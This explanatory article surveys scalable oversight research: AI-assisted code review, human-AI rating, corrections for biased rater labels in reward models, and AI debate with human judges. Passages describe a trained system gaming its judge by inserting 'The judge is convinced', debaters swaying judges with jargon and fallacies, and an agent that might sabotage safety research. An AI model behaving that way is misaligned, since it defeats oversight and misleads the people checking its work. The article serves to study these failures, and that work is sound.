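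CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs deliberately inserted into code than OpenAI's paid human reviewers did. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Those who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. They seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms, and a designer should not assume that they also looked for bugs CriticGPT had missed.

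McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is encouraging, but the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and some raters may have deferred to a persuasive but mistaken critique. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce new consistent biases into labels.

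OpenAI later replaced this approach with a reviewer that can read a whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, accept that it misses some faults in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They want it to report findings that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

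Suppose a real fault would take 30 minutes to fix later, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct saves 9 minutes on average, while one with a 30% chance loses 3. This leaves out the harm when the reviewer makes no comment and a developer assumes the code is safe. Trębacz and colleagues call such over-reliance a serious risk.

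Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. That suggests the comments are often useful, but it doesn't measure their accuracy, since an author may defer to a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. The reviewer also shares an underlying model with OpenAI's code-writing agent, so the two may miss the same faults. As the reviewer got less computing time, its ability to find known faults fell faster on the agent's code than on human-written code.

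### When people and AI do better together

Whether people working with AI do better than either would alone depends heavily on which was better to begin with. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). By the same comparison, they did better when people had been better than the AI and worse when the AI had been better. They also tended to do worse on decisions, which include rating, and better on creating content. In the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, there was no clear overall loss or gain.

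*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents carry out and update with little human involvement, covers 420 papers and reports that human-AI combinations beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. This does not contradict the earlier result. If a person scores 70%, an AI 90% and the two together 80%, the combination is better than the person but worse than the AI. A designer who reports only the comparison with people alone will make the AI help look more successful than it is.

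One way to benefit from both AI and human raters is to have people judge the cases they are better at. Jain and colleagues did this for 1,918 sentences. The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote of lay raters was right on 80.6%. The researchers estimated the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and measuring how often the valid runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone.

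Giving the raters search results and quotations raised overall accuracy again, to 91.3%. Some of that increase may have come from practice, because the researchers opened this experiment to people who had taken part before. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they measured accuracy on, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences.

Dividing cases by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes unchecked. About 125 of the fact-checker's roughly 236 wrong verdicts were on sentences above the cut-off, so no person would have seen them. A designer should also send people a random sample of confident verdicts. Otherwise, nobody will notice if the AI becomes confidently wrong about some new kind of output.

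### Choose the kind of help

The accuracy figures from the fact-checking experiment roughly indicate when a verdict is worth showing. If these figures stayed the same as the AI improved, showing raters quotations would work best while the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Showing them the full report would be best only between about 74% and 76%, and above that, using the AI's verdict without a rater would be best. In practice, raters would also do better on easier items, so these cut-offs are only illustrative. They do suggest that paying a rater who mostly repeats the AI's verdict adds little.

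If the labels exist to catch the AI's errors, or to train a model that makes similar errors, raters' accuracy when the AI is wrong matters more than their average accuracy. The full report lowered accuracy the most in those cases. A designer who wants independent labels should therefore start by showing raters quotations, test results or other material they can check themselves, and withhold the AI's verdict at least until they have recorded their own.

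The value of AI help also depends on the rater. Quotations helped new lay raters with difficult sentences but did not help practised raters, so a designer should compare assisted and unassisted work again as raters improve. Specialists may use a list of suspected faults well because they can reject the invented ones. A lay rater who cannot check an AI's claim about surgery will gain little from a longer explanation of it, so that item should go to an expert.

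### Look for deference in the data

Raters can do better overall with AI help while still deferring to the AI when it is wrong. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) recommends splitting the results by whether the AI was right. If assisted raters do worse than unassisted raters on the items the AI got wrong, they are over-relying on it. If they still make mistakes on the items it got right, they are under-relying on it to some extent, although the help may be useful overall.

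Unusually similar scores are another warning sign. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's answer without guidance had scores with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. If each had answered every question independently with a 74% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 6 points. Among the ten people who worked without AI, it was 12 points. Scores can also be more alike because some questions are harder than others, so a designer should check whether raters agree specifically on the AI's wrong answers.

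Testing whether raters defer to the AI requires many examples where the AI is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 61.5% to 45% on these items, a designer would need about 140 independent ratings in each group. If the AI is wrong on one item in ten, the designer would have to collect about 1,400 ratings per group from ordinary work. Adding known mistakes that the AI has actually made would reduce this number, but adding too many would make raters more suspicious than usual and hide the deference the test is meant to find.

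## Correct for rater errors when the reward model is trained

Some labels will be wrong despite careful recruitment, training and page design, and a project may have to use labels someone else collected years ago. A designer can still change how the reward model learns from these labels. The obvious place to start is β, the rationality parameter in the standard preference formula.

### One β for every label

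Suppose four raters compare two answers to the earlier question about a share price that rises and then falls by 50%. Three prefer the answer that says the price is back where it started, and one prefers the correct answer. The formula fits these labels best when it gives the wrong answer a 75% chance of winning:

logistic(β × gap) = 3/4, so β × gap = ln 3, or about 1.10

In this example, the wrong answer scores higher than the correct one at every positive β. The gap is 1.10 when β is 1, 2.20 when β is 0.5, and about 11 when β is 0.1. Lowering β is meant to express less trust in the raters, but here it widens the gap, because under the formula unreliable raters would split three to one only if the difference in quality were large.

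### A separate β for each label

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each label its own β. An AI judge estimates D, the probability that the answer the rater chose reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets

β = logistic(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which β is one half, and k sets how sharply β falls around that point. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.9 gets a β of about 0.018, and a label with D = 0.1 gets 0.982.

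Suppose the judge gives the three wrong share-price labels a D of 0.9 and the correct one a D of 0.1. During training, each label pulls the scores towards the answer it favours, with a force of β times the probability the formula currently gives to the opposite choice. The scores settle where the forces balance. If g is the correct answer's lead, that happens when

3 × 0.018 × logistic(0.018g) = 0.982 × logistic(−0.982g)

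which gives a g of about 3.6. The same four labels that put the wrong answer 1.1 points ahead now put the correct answer 3.6 points ahead.

This result depends on the one rater who got the item right. If all four had chosen the wrong answer, a tiny β would reduce their labels' influence on the reward model, but no label would favor the right answer. The reward model could then get the item right only by learning from correct labels on similar items. If each rater independently has a 25% chance of being right, about 32% of items with four labels will have no correct label. With one label per item, the figure is 75%.

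D also needs to describe the chosen answer, not just the question. If the judge only estimated how misleading the question was, all four labels would get the same β, and the wrong answer would still win. When Horter and colleagues tried this on a small dataset, the trained model chose the correct answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with β fixed at 1 (9.9%). It chose correctly 54.6% of the time when D depended on the chosen answer.

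### Results with simulated raters

Horter and colleagues took two sets of multiple-choice questions written to provoke cognitive biases and reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. They generated the labels themselves instead of collecting them from people. By default, each question got three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model with 7 billion parameters, and counted how often the language model chose correctly on new questions.

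The larger dataset has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Before this training, the language model was right 42.4% of the time. Training with a separate β for each label raised that to 67.6%. With β fixed at 1, which leaves the labels uncorrected, it fell to 1.8%, although a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer. Other fixed values and random values of β did no better than 1.

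| Biased labels per correct label | β fixed at 1 | Separate β for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method also worked with a second language model, raising its accuracy from 45.8% before training to 60.0%. It did not significantly change the first model's score on a general test of truthfulness. On the smaller dataset of 205 questions, the corrected model scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for fixed values of β. The corrected model scored 8.3 points higher than the untrained model, but this difference could be due to chance because there were only 21 test questions.

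The comparison with the untrained model probably overstates the method's benefit a little. Guessing between two answers would score 50%, so the untrained model's score of 42.4% suggests it sometimes failed to give a usable answer. Training rewarded answers in the required format, which may account for part of the gain. The comparison with fixed β does not have this problem, because both models received the same format training.

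### How much depends on the judge

Results varied widely between biases around the average of 67.6%. Compared with fixed β, the correction raised the model's accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which the judge was less than 55% accurate.

Horter and colleagues stress that a poor judge did not make results worse. But models trained with fixed β were already wrong on almost every question, so there was little room to get worse. A mistaken judge can do real damage when results are not already that bad. If the judge gave the correct share-price label a D of 0.9 and the three wrong ones a D of 0.1, the wrong answer's lead would grow from 1.1 to about 5.8.

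For some biases, the judge consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one. Horter and colleagues tested the judge on 20 examples with known answers for each bias and reversed its scores where they pointed the wrong way. This took only 580 examples for 29 biases. Twenty examples are enough to catch a judge that is nearly always wrong, but too few to reliably tell whether a judge is right slightly more or slightly less than half the time. A judge that is right 60% of the time on some bias has about a 13% chance of getting fewer than half of 20 examples right, and reversing its scores on that evidence would make it less accurate.

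The experiment on the larger dataset used k = 30 and θ = 0.40, also chosen with the help of known answers. With these settings, β is 0.95 when D is 0.3 and 0.05 when D is 0.5, so the formula mostly either keeps a label or discards it.

That raises the question of whether the raters' labels contribute anything. After calibration, the judge identified the biased answer in 82.2% of a separate set of pairs, so following its verdicts might have been more accurate than using the trained model, which scored 67.6%. When correct and biased labels were equally common, the trained model scored 82.7%, about the same as the judge. On the smaller dataset, a stronger judge was right on 98% of pairs, twice the trained model's score. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random values of β. They did not test deleting the labels that the judge flagged or training directly on the judge's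 verdicts.

A designer should run both of those comparisons, for the same reason that AI help for raters should have to beat simply trusting the AI. The correction is more likely to help where raters are right about most items and the judge can recognise a few particular traps, because the raters' labels would then supply information the judge lacks. None of the three label mixes in the table tests this, because at least half the labels for every question were wrong.

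### When a bias might be a preference

Lowering β allows an AI judge to decide that a person's stated choice is not what they really want. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. They also argue that although mental shortcuts may save people time, a model should not adopt them uncritically when its users may accept its answers with little questioning.

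This is a good defence of correcting the share-price labels, since a rater who did the sum would presumably agree with the correction. The defence is weaker when the supposed bias could be something the person values. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may be impatient, or may need the money today. The smaller dataset includes the sunk cost fallacy, continuing with something because of what you have already spent on it. A person who finishes a dull course they have paid for might be making that mistake, or might care about finishing what they start.

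The psychological experiments show that many people make an error on a certain kind of question, but they don't show that a particular rater made it on a particular item. Some people who choose the feminist bank teller may just have understood the words differently.

Coyne distinguishes between raters whose labels are evidence about facts and raters whose labels count as votes. Correcting evidence is no more paternalistic than correcting someone's arithmetic, but lowering β for a voter takes away part of their vote because an AI judge rates their reasons as bad. A designer can restrict the correction to questions with a correct answer and keep the original labels so that it can be reversed. Showing raters a sample of the choices the judge discounted, along with the reason, would also help. If they understand the explanation and still stand by choices that have no checkable answer, the judge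 is probably treating preferences as errors.

### Why labels alone cannot identify errors

The method needs the examples with known answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that a person's behaviour does not determine what they want unless one assumes something about how they make mistakes.

They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Even a record of what someone would do in every situation therefore rules out no reward function.

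The preference formula contains a small version of this problem. Reversing the sign of β and of both scores leaves the probability unchanged:

logistic(β(r_A − r_B)) = logistic((−β)((−r_A) − (−r_B)))

The three wrong share-price labels could come from people who want the right answer and make a mistake, or from people who want the wrong answer and choose it reliably. Collecting more labels won't show which explanation is correct.

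Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't dismiss the second explanation as needlessly complicated. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so both are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are even simpler. For example, the explanation that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes doesn't have to describe human biases. Choosing between explanations requires assumptions about what people want or how well they reason, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, and observation can't provide these.

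When raters judge factual answers, it is easy to defend the assumption that they are trying to pick the correct one. Designers can then use items with known answers to find where raters go wrong. Questions of tone or taste have no known correct answers, so a correction would depend on the designer's opinion of what raters ought to prefer.

### Learning how people go wrong

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a model can learn a person's biases instead of being given a list of them in advance. They trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, including the mistakes, and then used it to infer from the person's behaviour what they wanted.

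The people were simulated, and they moved around small grids where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some looked only a few steps ahead, some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones, and some were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them. One planned perfectly. Each also had a noisy version that made random mistakes.

One method learned from 7,000 examples in which the researchers knew what the person wanted, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. A second method had no such examples, but started from the assumption that people plan almost perfectly and adjusted from there. An agent that used the inferred rewards earned 89.5% of the maximum with the first method and 86.4% with the second. When the researchers assumed that people only make random mistakes, the agent earned 79.7%. When they removed the second method's starting assumption, the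 agent earned 2.6%, much as Armstrong and Mindermann would predict.

The first method resembles using known-answer items to learn how raters err. The second would be a poor model for trap items because it starts by assuming that people are nearly always right.

Learning biases from data also had a drawback, because the neural network was not a perfect planner. When the simulated person planned perfectly, the two methods earned about 86–87% of the maximum, while an exact planner earned 98%. For all five biased people without random noise, the exact planner beat the first method despite ignoring their biases. But for some of the noisy ones, it earned as little as 9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need a middle ground between learning biases from data and building in those already known. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety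 and Security* (2025) still describes learning a model of the relevant human biases as ambitious.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that behaviour with a correctly modelled bias can reveal more about what people want than perfectly rational behaviour. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, so that mistake reveals their preference. Preference labels can work in a similar way. Raters who always pick the better answer will be unanimous whether it is slightly better or far better. If they sometimes make mistakes when the answers are close, the size of the majority shows how large the difference is.

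This benefit depends on having the right model of the rater. Chan and colleagues also found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring their behaviour, as happened to the language model trained with a fixed β. However, a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed only noise. A correction may therefore be useful even if the designer doesn't know the precise error rate.

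Chan and colleagues used simulations because real people have a mixture of biases, some undiscovered, and because researchers cannot observe what a person truly wants, so they cannot check whether they inferred it correctly. The second problem is much smaller in factual rating, where researchers can compare their inferences with ground truth, so factual rating is a good place to try these methods on people.

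A rater may also misjudge an output because they have a false belief about what the AI did. For example, a reviewer might approve a program because they think the AI tested it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling such beliefs to interpret feedback better. They work out mathematically what remains ambiguous in this interpretation and when the ambiguity disappears, and suggest using large AI models to build the model of the rater's beliefs.

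### Reading a label in reverse

If most raters are wrong about some kind of item, their labels still contain information, because a designer can reverse them. A β between 0 and 1 can make a label count for less but never make it count for the other answer. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use a different correction that can. For each pair, they estimate a probability ε that the recorded label is the opposite of the true preference:

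P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the usual formula would give that choice if labels never flipped. When ε is 0, this is the usual formula. When ε is 0.5, the label has no effect, and above 0.5 it counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. If ε is 0.8 for the share-price pair, the three-to-one labels fit best when the correct answer has a 92% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a reward 2.4 points higher than the wrong answer's. The correct answer would still come out ahead if all four labels were wrong.

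Xu and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in public datasets, choosing which pairs to flip by features such as answer length. With 40% flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with their method ranked 78.9% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.0% for the standard method.

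They assume that noise usually comes from outside influences and not from errors in people's reasoning, so their flips represent distraction and tampering. Their guarantee also requires an accurate estimate of ε, which can't be obtained from the labels alone. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and p with 1 − p gives the same probability of each label. The share-price labels therefore fit just as well if ε is 0.2 and the correct answer has only an 8% chance of being preferred.

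To get around this, the method first estimates ε from what the language model learns early in training, before it starts to memorise the mistakes. That is reasonable if the general patterns in the labels are correct. But if a trap fools most raters, the general pattern may be the error itself, and known answers would then be needed to identify which labels to reverse.

### Real raters' labels

The four experiments described here, by Horter, Xu, Shah, Chan and their colleagues, all used simulated errors. Recent work closer to ordinary labelling mostly addresses related problems. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied human raters, but they changed the raters' behaviour to fit the formula instead of changing the formula.

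*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes combining human annotation with AI curation of the labels. The developers found AI models more efficient and reliable than their annotators on mathematics and coding, partly because annotators may not know every type of problem. Reward models trained on carefully verified data did substantially better on benchmarks. This supports checking doubtful labels before training, although the better scores don't show which rater errors the checking removed.

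Another approach uses raters' response times. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to handle raters with different preferences. Both draw on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person gathers evidence until it favours one option clearly enough to choose, which happens sooner when the difference between the options is larger.

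Giving more weight to fast labels could strengthen the error on trap items. A rater who immediately decides that the share price is back where it started will seem to have a strong preference, while one who stops to do the sum will seem unsure. This is an inference, but a designer can check it by comparing response times for right and wrong labels on matched trap and control items.

Expert checks can also help decide which labels to trust. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) measures how individual labels affect a reward model and uses expert feedback to analyse labels from non-experts. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) studies how many such checks an algorithm needs to learn when to rely on an evaluator. In a simulation, checking about one interaction in 20 was enough, and further checks added little. The algorithm failed to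 learn when fewer than about one in 100 were checked. It is not yet known whether these proportions hold for real annotators.

A direct test with real raters would not be hard to design. The designer could collect ordinary labels on matched trap and control items, then train four reward models: one with a fixed β, one with a separate β for each label, one without the labels that the judge flagged, and one on the judge's verdicts instead of the raters' labels. Testing all four on new items with known answers, separately for each type of error, would show whether the correction adds anything to the judge. The control items would show whether the correction also discounts raters who were right.

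## Limit the harm from errors nobody has located

A designer can correct a reasoning error only after someone has found it, and pilots and known-answer items will miss some errors. Research on how to supervise systems whose work people cannot fully check, known as scalable oversight, offers two ways to limit the damage. One is to give the judge a second AI that argues against the first. The other is to accept a conclusion only if it would still hold with a certain number of the human answers wrong.

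### Why debate needs truth to have an advantage

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides which is right. Training rewards the system that wins, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. Suppose an automatic checker has flagged a file, and one debater argues that the file is probably faulty because the checker catches 90% of faults. The other can reply that only 9 of the last 108 flagged files had a fault. A reviewer who would have overlooked that figure may see why it matters once a debater points it out.

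Debate relies on true arguments persuading judges more reliably than false ones. Suppose two equally able debaters do their best, and the judge picks the true side 60% of the time. A system that could choose its side would win more often by arguing for the truth, so training it to win would push it towards honesty. On questions where the judge picks the true side only 40% of the time, the same training would push it towards the false answer.

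The 2018 debate proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false claim often needs other false claims to support it, and an opponent has to expose only one of them. Group discussions of reasoning puzzles give this some support, since people usually gave up a wrong answer when someone explained the right one. But a debater on the wrong side never concedes, and may find a more convincing false argument than any rater would have thought of.

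### Experiments with human judges

*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) found that short arguments for two competing answers did not make people more accurate. *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested longer debates between people who had read a story that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where they heard only one side. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported a similar experiment with AI debaters, in which human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments.

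Judges in those experiments had little reason to favour either answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy left it at about 60%.

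Mainstream judges were 15 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while sceptics were only 5 points more accurate, a gap that could be due to chance. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by seven points. The difference came from consultancy, which lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptics' from 59% to 64%.

Much of debate's lead therefore reflects the harm a consultant can do by arguing for the wrong answer. When judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% finished with the right answer. So a designer would also need to compare debate with open consultancy, where the AI argues for its own answer.

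The largest recent experiment with human judges found a bigger gain from debate but lower final accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, saw one of several kinds of debate or consultancy, and chose again. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

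The gain is statistically significant, but it probably overstates the benefit of debate. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be a return to chance level after an unlucky start. With roughly 100 people in each condition, the final 58% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Several AI models weaker than the debaters picked the true statement 85–93% of the time before seeing any debate. A designer who has such a model, and no reason to distrust it, would get better labels by asking it directly.

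Pooling judges' verdicts improved accuracy, and confident judges were right more often. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy after the debate reached 65%. In a larger pool of judges who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who reported a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% in groups that talked after the debate. Unlike the bat-and-ball problem, these questions had no solution that one person could demonstrate to the others.

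### When a debater exploits the judge

Debaters can also win by presenting their case misleadingly. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had two AI systems argue over who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. In some debates, the researchers rewrote the speeches of one side, either the true or the false one, to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge. Across 369 judges, this moved verdicts towards the side with the rewritten speeches by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

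Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated version of a debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none in the opposite direction, so the result overstates the effect of an average rhetorical trick. But training would also select for whatever sways the judge, and over far more attempts. The experiment was too small to show which of the four tricks worked.

Only 30% of the judges who could have spotted the manipulated side did so. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for those who missed it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. But people who reason well may be more likely to mention evidence, so a designer should test whether telling judges to look for it helps.

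Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not have caused this 22-point gap, because the true side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, and one pair may have been harder. Swapping the order within each story would show whether order matters.

If both debaters learn the same tricks, the effects may partly cancel out. A reasoning error that most judges share is harder to offset, because it often favours one answer. In the debate about the flagged file, both sides can use jargon, but only the side that calls the file faulty benefits when the judge ignores how rare faults are.

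### Why the results differ

| Study | What the judges lacked | Comparison | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | 60% (no arguments) | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Knowledge of the research | 60% (consultancy) | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Knowledge of the subject | 49% (consultancy) | 58% |

The two highest scores come from debates about a text that only the debaters had read. The debaters could settle a dispute by revealing what the text said, and judges had no earlier belief to give up. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and least when it has to change someone's mind. That would also explain why debate had mixed results with AI judges in their experiments, since those models already knew most of the answers unless the researchers had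 instructed them to hold a false belief.

The gap in ability between debaters and judge may matter too. Earlier work with AI judges suggests that debate works best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The human experiments did not vary this gap directly. Their debates also differed in length. Rahman and colleagues let judges question the debaters, while Carro and colleagues limited each debater to three turns of 100 words.

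These three recent human experiments used debaters that had not trained against human judges, so they do not show whether judges would stay accurate against a system trained to win. Experiments with AI judges provide preliminary evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, a system that trained without an opponent learned to put remarks like "The judge is convinced" into its answers. Adding an opponent and a final rebuttal let a weakened judge nearly match the accuracy of a normal judge that saw no rebuttal, but the weakened judge still became less reliable as training went on.

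### Accept only claims that survive wrong answers

Debate does not help if the judge still makes the same error after hearing both sides. Geoffrey Irving, who leads work on debate at AISI, proposed a partial remedy in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The remedy is for long debates that split a complex problem into simpler ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes this kind of debate. A person judges only a few small questions, and one wrong answer can decide the whole debate.

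Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and another, Bob, tries to defeat it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set containing at most a fraction ε of all questions. Whenever the debate depends on a human answer to a question in that set, Bob may replace the answer with any other. The judge accepts Alice's claim only if she still wins.

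Suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and ε is 2%, so Bob may overturn two answers. If a claim rests on a single human answer, Bob can defeat the claim by overturning that answer. If it rests on the majority of five independent answers, all in its favour, the claim survives because three still support it after Bob overturns two. Three supporting answers would not be enough, because overturning two would reverse the majority. If Bob could overturn three answers, he could defeat a claim with five supporting answers but not one with seven.

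The rule works because Bob may choose any two questions, including the two that people actually get wrong. If Alice's claim survives Bob's best choice, it also survives the real errors, so nobody has to find them. If ε is too low, this guarantee no longer holds.

The five answers must address different questions. Five raters who answer the same question may all make the same mistake, and Bob needs to overturn the answer to that question only once. The answers must also be independent, so that no single mistake could make several of them wrong.

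With this protection, the judge will also reject some true claims. A correct claim fails the test if it depends on one excellent piece of evidence, so a rejection means only that the claim had too little support. A designer could apply the idea to an ordinary review by listing the human judgements behind an important approval and checking whether mistakes in any two of them would reverse it. Nobody seems to have tested this on raters.

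In a real debate, Bob's set of questions would be far too large to write out. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the argument begins. For each question, the protocol asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer, then resets him to his saved state. It checks that Bob stays within his limit by testing Cliff on randomly chosen questions. If ε is 1%, Cliff should reject at most about 10 of every 1,000 answers. This check is easy to run because it needs no human answers, but Cliff has to work out a whole strategy in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid that.

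### Which questions the error rate covers

A 1% error rate measured on ordinary questions may not hold when a debater chooses the questions. Suppose there are a million equally likely questions and people get 1% of them wrong. A trained debater could draw only on those 10,000 questions, and people would then be wrong on every question in the debate.

Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those trained debaters end up asking. Developers can observe the debaters' questions but may not know the normal mix. In either case, they have to assume that the error rate is below ε.

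An audit based on ordinary work could therefore miss the problem. A designer should choose audit questions with known answers from among those that real debates reached. The designer should also draw new ones as training continues, because the debaters may move towards questions where judges are weak.

### Objections to the proposal

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked in a comment how anyone could set ε. Many of the questions that matter have no ground truth to compare with people's answers, so an experiment cannot measure how often those answers are wrong.

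Irving suggests two ways to choose ε. Sometimes a larger team with more expertise and time can produce better answers, and developers can compare these with ordinary judgements to get some idea of ε. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system is still useful, which may differ from how often people err. If people are wrong on 3% of questions but useful work stops when ε exceeds 2%, developers would choose 2% and lose the guarantee.

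Dai's other objection concerns hard questions for which only a tiny fraction of what people might be asked is relevant. He imagined replacing the human judge with a source that always answers correctly whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alice wants to show that a particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to hers, so Bob can overturn every relevant answer without reaching his limit. Alice can win only if she can prove the claim without help.

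Irving's reply to Dai covered only the choice of ε. The objection seems serious for specialised subjects, because questions on a subject such as a rare drug interaction may be far less than 1% of all medical questions. Bob could overturn the answers to all of them, and the judge would reject every claim that depended on those answers, true or false. Measuring ε within the specialised subject would let Bob overturn fewer answers, but developers would need to know how often people err on that subject.

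Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that one number cannot describe human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and a manipulator can steer their mistakes in a chosen direction. A debater could therefore raise the error rate during the debate, even if developers had measured it correctly beforehand.

### Errors shared across a body of research

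Undetected errors would be especially dangerous if people used AI systems to research whether other AI systems are safe. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving consider an AI agent that might sabotage research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's safety case depends on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, being good at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

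Systematic human error threatens the link between winning debates and honesty, and Irving says the sketch treats this as a weak point. One safeguard it proposes, in *Can we trust the judge?*, is to keep Alice fixed while training Bob against her, so that he searches for flaws a human judge might miss. This would find more of her errors, but the judge would still have to recognise them.

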